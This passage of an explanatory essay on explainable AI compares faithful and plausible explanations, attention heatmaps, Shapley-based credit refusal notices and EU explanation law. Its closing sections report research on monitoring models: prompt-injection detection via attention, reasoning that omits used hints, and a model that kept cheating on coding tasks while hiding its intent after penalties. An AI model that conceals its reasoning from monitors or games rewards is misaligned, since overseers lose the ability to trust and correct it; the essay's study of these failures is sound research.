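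The second premise is false if "plausible" means that the explanation matches what people would have said. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a network that recognizes a bee in a photograph by the flower. A heatmap that highlights the petals may only puzzle people, but they understand immediately if a caption adds that the network used the flower. The caption makes the explanation comprehensible but no more like a human one, since people don't identify bees by flowers.

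Faithful explanations that people find unconvincing can be the most valuable ones. Rudin describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. A radiologist would find "portable" absurd as a reason for a diagnosis, which is why the hospital needs to know about it. A score that compares explanations with radiologists' markings would rank a true explanation that reveals this fault below a false one that highlights the lungs.

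Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "plausibility". *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of *the model*. Someone who knows that networks often exploit such shortcuts could find the "portable" explanation plausible in this sense. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), by contrast, calls for explanations that agree with human knowledge and intuition, so that people accept and interpret them more easily. Users benefit when explanations are easier to interpret, but making an explanation easier to accept helps them only if it deserves to be accepted.

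Plausibility has value of its own when the question is whether an output is right, rather than why the network produced it. The physician in Mullenbach and colleagues' study could read a highlighted snippet and see whether it supported the diagnosis code. If it did, the code was well founded, even if the network had reached that code in some other way. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) applies the same reasoning in its proposed scheme for grading written explanations, which marks down a justification if the evaluator considers its evidence implausible. This rule is sensible for claims about the world because evaluators know something about the world, but few of them know anything comparable about the inside of a network.

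### Making the explanation true as people read it

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg show that even a faithful explanation can mislead. They study classifiers with two parts. A selector chooses some words from the text, and a predictor, which sees only those words, produces the output:

ŷ = predictor(words that the selector chose from x)

Researchers had considered the highlighted words a faithful explanation by construction, because the predictor had nothing else to go on.

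Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its developers also trained it to select the words people would highlight. People avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which reaches the same verdict from that word. The explanation is convincing, and the predictor did rely on "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict.

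In this example, training for plausibility hides the real reason. A developer who rewarded only accurate predictions might have seen "Iran" highlighted and discovered the prejudice.

A selector can also encode its prediction in the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. To test whether the positions chosen by real selectors carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the classifier's output from the positions alone. For IMDb reviews, where random guessing gives 50%, it was right 69% of the time with one published method and 54% with another. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions, not that they did.

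Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal for explanations, even though highlighted words that work as a code look odd to readers. People explain things for many purposes, such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. Plausibility serves persuasion, but the person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a faithful explanation of a wrong output to an innocent mistake, and a merely persuasive one to a lie. They therefore call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". This matters even if the network has no intention to deceive, because its developers decide what to reward.

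Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different role for human expectations. When people see highlighted words, they assume a story about how those words are connected with the output. They may take the words for a summary on which the system based its verdict, or for evidence that supports a verdict based on the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to be faithful and also to be true under the story people read into it, which they call *aligned* faithfulness.

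The two-part classifiers fail because readers assume the selector only summarizes the text, when its choice of words may already determine the output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore have the predictor classify the full text first. The selector then chooses some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same output for those words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words are sufficient for the output, so readers who take them as supporting evidence will not be wrong. For a review that contains both "great" and "superb", highlighting either word would pass, because the procedure does not require the explanation to be exclusive or the highlighted word to be necessary.

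By the same standard, an attention heatmap from an LSTM classifier can be misaligned. It correctly shows the weights on the hidden states, but readers take it to be about the words.

Aligned faithfulness also gives the human evaluation that Wiegreffe and Pinter call for a better purpose than the one they had in mind. Researchers can ask people what they think a heatmap means, get a definite claim such as "the verdict would change without this word", and test that claim directly on the network. Asking whether the heatmap convinces people reveals little about the network.

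### Explanations that language models write

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose that resembles a person's reasons, so readers have even less cause for suspicion than with a heatmap. One test of an explanation is whether people who have read it can predict the model's answers to related questions. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, by this test, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, often misled people about how the models behave. Explanations by the newer models that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2026 helped with prediction on average, but some still misled every predictor. In the car dilemma, GPT-5.2 gave a principle that a person might respectably give, and nothing in its wording showed that the answer would change if the men and women were swapped.

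## Which definition fits which practical use?

Whether an explanation has to be exclusive, necessary, sufficient or plausible depends on who needs it and what they will use it for. GPT-5.2's principle in the car dilemma, for example, would satisfy someone who wanted only a respectable reason, but it would mislead someone who had to predict the model's next choice.

### Finding a fault in a model

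A developer investigating a wrong output needs a faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful one can hide the source of the error and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing. The explanation need not be exclusive, because a network can have several faults and finding even one helps.

The highlighted words need not be necessary either. Suppose the medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images is given an image with both this word and a shadow on the lung, and either is enough for the diagnosis. Covering the word then doesn't change the diagnosis, but the network will still misdiagnose a healthy patient whose image says "portable". It is more useful to know that the word is sufficient, because a developer who finds that "portable" produces the diagnosis by itself has demonstrated the fault.

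Plausibility is a poor guide when a model's output is wrong, since a faithful explanation of a wrong output will often look wrong too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* advises against testing faithfulness with human-provided answers because people need explanations of incorrect predictions as much as of correct ones.

Attention heatmaps can suggest where to look, and a false lead wastes only an experiment. But false leads may be common. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Mohankumar and others, who found that attention over an LSTM gave a lot of weight to punctuation in several datasets. They also describe a study by Bai and others of what can happen when someone adds meaningless tokens such as "A", "B" and "C" to every document. The network may treat one of them as important for the positive class because that token's representation has come to resemble that of "good". A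 developer who saw "A" highlighted might search the reviews for a nonexistent link between the letter and praise.

A heatmap with nothing suspicious in it is even harder to interpret. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, and some wrongly indicated that a normal network relied on such a signal. The study did not cover attention weights, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. Explanations seem more useful for checking a suspected problem than for finding an unknown one.

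Attention has been more useful for learning what a component does in general. Bibal and colleagues cite studies of BERT and GPT-2 in which particular heads attended to direct objects, the nouns that pronouns refer to, or particular parts of speech. These findings can help a developer choose which head to test, but they don't explain any single output.

### Showing that a model ignores a forbidden factor

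An auditor who wants to show that a hiring model does not use gender has a much harder task, because the claim covers every applicant. Write f(x, g) for the model's output for an application x from a person of gender g. The claim is that

f(x, g) = f(x, g′)  for all x, g and g′

No explanation of a single output can establish that a hiring model ignores gender. An explanation that mentions only work experience may be faithful but incomplete, since experience and gender may each have been sufficient for the rejection. An auditor needs an exhaustive account of what the model uses.

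Jain and Wallace's demand for exclusivity is most reasonable in an audit for gender bias, though only in part. The auditor has to rule out every rival explanation that involves gender, but doesn't have to choose between explanations that differ only in how much weight they give to experience and qualifications.

Testing whether a word is necessary can also miss the use of a forbidden factor. Suppose an application contains "she", "her" and "women's chess club", and the model subtracts five points if it finds any of them. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the score. The auditor has to change all signs of gender at once, in many applications.

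Such a test can put an upper bound on the share of applications for which gender matters, but it can't prove that the share is zero. If the share is p, the chance that swapping the gender in n randomly chosen applications never changes the output is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 swaps without a change, the auditor can be 95% confident that gender matters in fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications, or 300 in 100,000.

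The test also misses proxies, which are permitted factors that correlate with the forbidden one. Whether this matters depends on the rule. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 change to American credit regulations removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains.

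Attention weights are unsuitable for checking whether a model uses forbidden information such as gender. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* describes networks that were penalized for attending to forbidden words, such as those that indicate gender. The networks learned to give these words very little weight while still relying on them, and lost little accuracy. The attention heatmaps misled people into thinking that a biased model did not use gender. Even when no one intends to deceive, an LSTM can mix information from "she" into neighbouring hidden states, so a low weight on "she" does not show that the model ignored it.

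Rudin's interpretable models are much better suited to showing which attributes a model uses. If a model consists of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, anyone can see that it uses sex but not race. The explanation is exhaustive because the rules are the whole model.

### Telling a person why they were refused

Since 1976, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in force.

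The rules therefore require a faithful explanation. One of their purposes is to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose their grounds, and a lender who could give any plausible reason would not have to disclose them. The rules do not require the reasons to be exclusive or each to be necessary, nor do they require an account of how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders may also choose their own method for selecting the reasons.

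Shanklin and colleagues examine a method proposed by Nair and other researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors that contribute to it. The method starts from the reference applicant, switches one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order of switching and names the factors with the largest averages.

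The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3, and inquiries (recent applications for credit) add 2.5.

In half of the possible orders, the credit history switches before utilization and adds nothing, while utilization adds the full 4. The reverse happens in the other half, so each gets an average of 2.

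| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons will name delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the lender's utilization figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

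Whether this notice omits a principal reason depends on what a principal reason is. The notice is accurate if it means a factor that bears a large share of the responsibility for the score, but omits the two most important reasons if it means a factor whose correction would help a lot. The first definition shares out the joint effect, which avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Both definitions apply to the same model, so no further experiment on it could decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues find that the regulations don't decide it either. However, the notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications, which counts against the Shapley ranking.

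Shapley values also don't distinguish "both" from "either". Suppose the model added the 4 points if the applicant had *either* a short history or high utilization. Whichever factor switched first would add 4 and the other nothing, so each would again get 2. Yet correcting one factor removes the whole penalty in the original example and none of it in this one.

A simple remedy would be to treat history and utilization as one factor and name it in the notice. Nair's method already groups related features into factors that applicants can understand. The combined factor would have a value of 4 and come first.

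The explanation also depends on the choice of reference applicant. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Compared with such a strong applicant, a person might fall short mainly on length of credit history, even if many people with equally short histories are approved. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who was only just approved, because the notice has to explain why the person was refused *rather than approved*. One method suggested in the official interpretation similarly compares the refused person with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

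An attention heatmap involves no such comparison, so it cannot answer this question. One also cannot simply read attention weights as shares of responsibility. Bibal and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention weights are not Shapley values, though attention flows, which are calculated from those weights, are.

### What European law requires

The main authority in the European Union is a 2025 judgment, case C-203/22, about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to such an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has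 to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. But the explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so providing only the algorithm would be unlawful, even though it is the most faithful explanation possible. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

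Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR comes first in a case like the Austrian one.

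Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the sections on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them. For systems listed in Annex III, those sections apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses affected by the delay.

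BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation has to let people recognize mistakes and discrimination and contest the decision. BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, wants official guidelines to require this under Article 86. Its proposal would require more than a list of main elements, since a person can recognize discrimination only if the explanation includes the factor responsible.

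### Telling a person what to change

The Court of Justice also said that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. Only this use requires the named factors to be necessary for the refusal, at least as a group, so that an applicant who changes them would no longer be refused.

In the credit example, the right advice depends on how far the applicant's log-odds exceed the lender's limit. The last three columns of this table show whether a correction would be enough if they exceed it by 3.5, 5 or 6.

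| Corrected factors | Fall in log-odds | 3.5 above | 5 above | 6 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 4 | yes | no | no |
| History and utilization | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Utilization and delinquency | 7 | yes | yes | yes |

An applicant 3.5 above the limit needs to correct only utilization. At 5 above, correcting the two factors in the Shapley notice is enough. Correcting the two with the largest individual effects is not, because the second adds nothing. At 6 above, neither pair is enough. No single ranking of the factors gives the best advice to all three applicants.

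Advice on how to get approved for credit should not be exclusive, because an applicant who knows several ways to get approved can choose a feasible one. For example, an applicant can't lengthen their credit history in a week but may be able to pay off a card.

Even advice that is correct about the model can fail in practice, because people can seldom change one factor by itself, as an intervention on the model does. Someone who pays off a card and closes the account has less debt but also less available credit, so utilization on the remaining cards may rise.

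Attention weights are of little use for this purpose because they do not show whether a change would raise or lower the score, how far the score would move, or which changes would work together.

### Deciding when to rely on a model

A user who can accept or reject a model's output needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation could help by letting the user predict how the model behaves, or by giving the user evidence to check.

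Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the first possibility. Participants tried to predict a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of other outputs. In a second test, they saw one input with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version. The models classified film reviews or used a table of personal data to predict income. From more than 2,100 responses, Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and a method that shows similar examples helped with altered inputs. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, which is a strong reason not to substitute ratings for this kind of test.

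Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced the human participants with a second network. This "student" learns to imitate a "teacher" network from examples of its outputs. Some students also get explanations during training, but none get them during the test, so an explanation cannot simply give away the answer. Its value is the resulting gain in the student's accuracy:

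value = accuracy of the student trained with explanations − accuracy of the student trained without

In this comparison, attention weights and integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one) were among the most helpful explanations on text classification and question answering. The ranking of methods was fairly consistent across different kinds of student.

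This is some of the best evidence in favour of attention, and it agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that an LSTM's weights can guide a simpler network. Neither result shows that the original network relied on the highlighted words. The students were also networks, which can use small differences between hundreds of weights, whereas people looking at a shaded text cannot. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) improved on ordinary attention by learning explanations that help the student as much as possible, so the same network can provide better explanations than its raw weights.

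In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied decisions that people make with a model's help. More than 1,600 crowd workers judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as the workers, with 84% of its answers right on reviews and 65% on the test questions. Some workers saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, either highlighted words or, in some cases, text written by experts.

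People and model together could do better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Even expert explanations did not solve this problem, so poor methods of generating explanations cannot be the only cause.

Later research is consistent with this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

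Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed exit much easier to check. The benefit disappeared when checking took as much effort with the explanation as without it.

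When a user has to judge the evidence for an output, the explanation should give sufficient evidence for that output in a form the user can check. It needs to be faithful only if the user has to judge the model itself, for example to predict which patients it will get wrong. Attention weights can serve as a reading aid where there is evidence to check, as in Mullenbach and colleagues' hospital summaries. A film review or a credit score offers less to check, and a convincing heatmap may only increase trust.

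### Monitoring a model for unsafe behaviour

A monitor watches a model in use and raises an alarm when the model may be doing something dangerous. It can use any signal that reliably appears before or during unsafe behaviour, whatever the signal's causal role, so the alarm does not have to be an explanation.

Attention can provide such a signal. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model is processing. The researchers found that when an attack succeeds, certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the attacker's. Measuring attention in these heads improved detection over earlier methods by up to 10 points on a standard scale of accuracy. The researchers chose the heads by testing them on known attacks, so the result doesn't support reading the weights of an arbitrary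 head.

An explanation also helps whoever has to decide what to do about each alarm. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions but also raises an alarm for 1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it will catch 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. Faithful explanations would help reviewers find the real alarms, which merely plausible explanations would make easier to dismiss.

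Many current monitors read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, but this reasoning may omit what matters most. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reply, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that a monitor doesn't need the reasoning to be faithful in every respect, as long as the model cannot carry out the dangerous task without writing down its steps. When they made the harmful task hard enough that the models had to reason in writing, the reasoning revealed what the models were doing. Necessity is valuable here, but it is a property of the written reasoning as a whole, not of particular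 words. A more capable model may be able to do the same task without visible reasoning, and the protection would then be lost.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless makes monitoring worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning included plans to cheat on programming tasks. With too much of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to. Similarly, the penalty in the deceptive attention experiments removed the evidence that the model used gendered words, but the model kept using them.

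Monitors can also use a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has made progress with tools that translate this activity into text, and that the company uses monitors based on them in its running systems. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Using them as a supplementary check is sensible while their faithfulness is uncertain. If two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe actions and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. A translation of internal activity is therefore most useful where it can reveal something that the written reasoning leaves out.

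### Uses and requirements

In the table, "necessary" and "sufficient" refer to the words or factors that the explanation names. In every case, people must be able to understand the explanation, which is different from finding it convincing.

| Use | Faithful? | Exclusive? | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Plausible? | Standing of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Yes | No | No | Helpful | No | Can suggest what to test |
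| Ruling out a forbidden factor | Yes, and exhaustive | Only towards rivals that involve the factor | No | Not enough | No | Unsuitable, since low weights prove nothing |
| Telling a person why they were refused | Yes, with all principal reasons | No | No | No | No | Unsuitable without a comparison to approved applicants |
| Telling a person what to change | Yes | No, several options are better | Yes, as a group | No | No, but the change must be feasible | Unsuitable, since they give no direction or size |
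| Deciding when to rely on a model | Only for judging the model itself | No | No | Yes, as evidence for the output | Only if more so for correct outputs | Can point to evidence that the user can check |
| Monitoring for unsafe behaviour | For investigating alarms | No | Helpful for written reasoning | No | No, and harmful as a training goal | Useful as one signal, from heads tested for the purpose |
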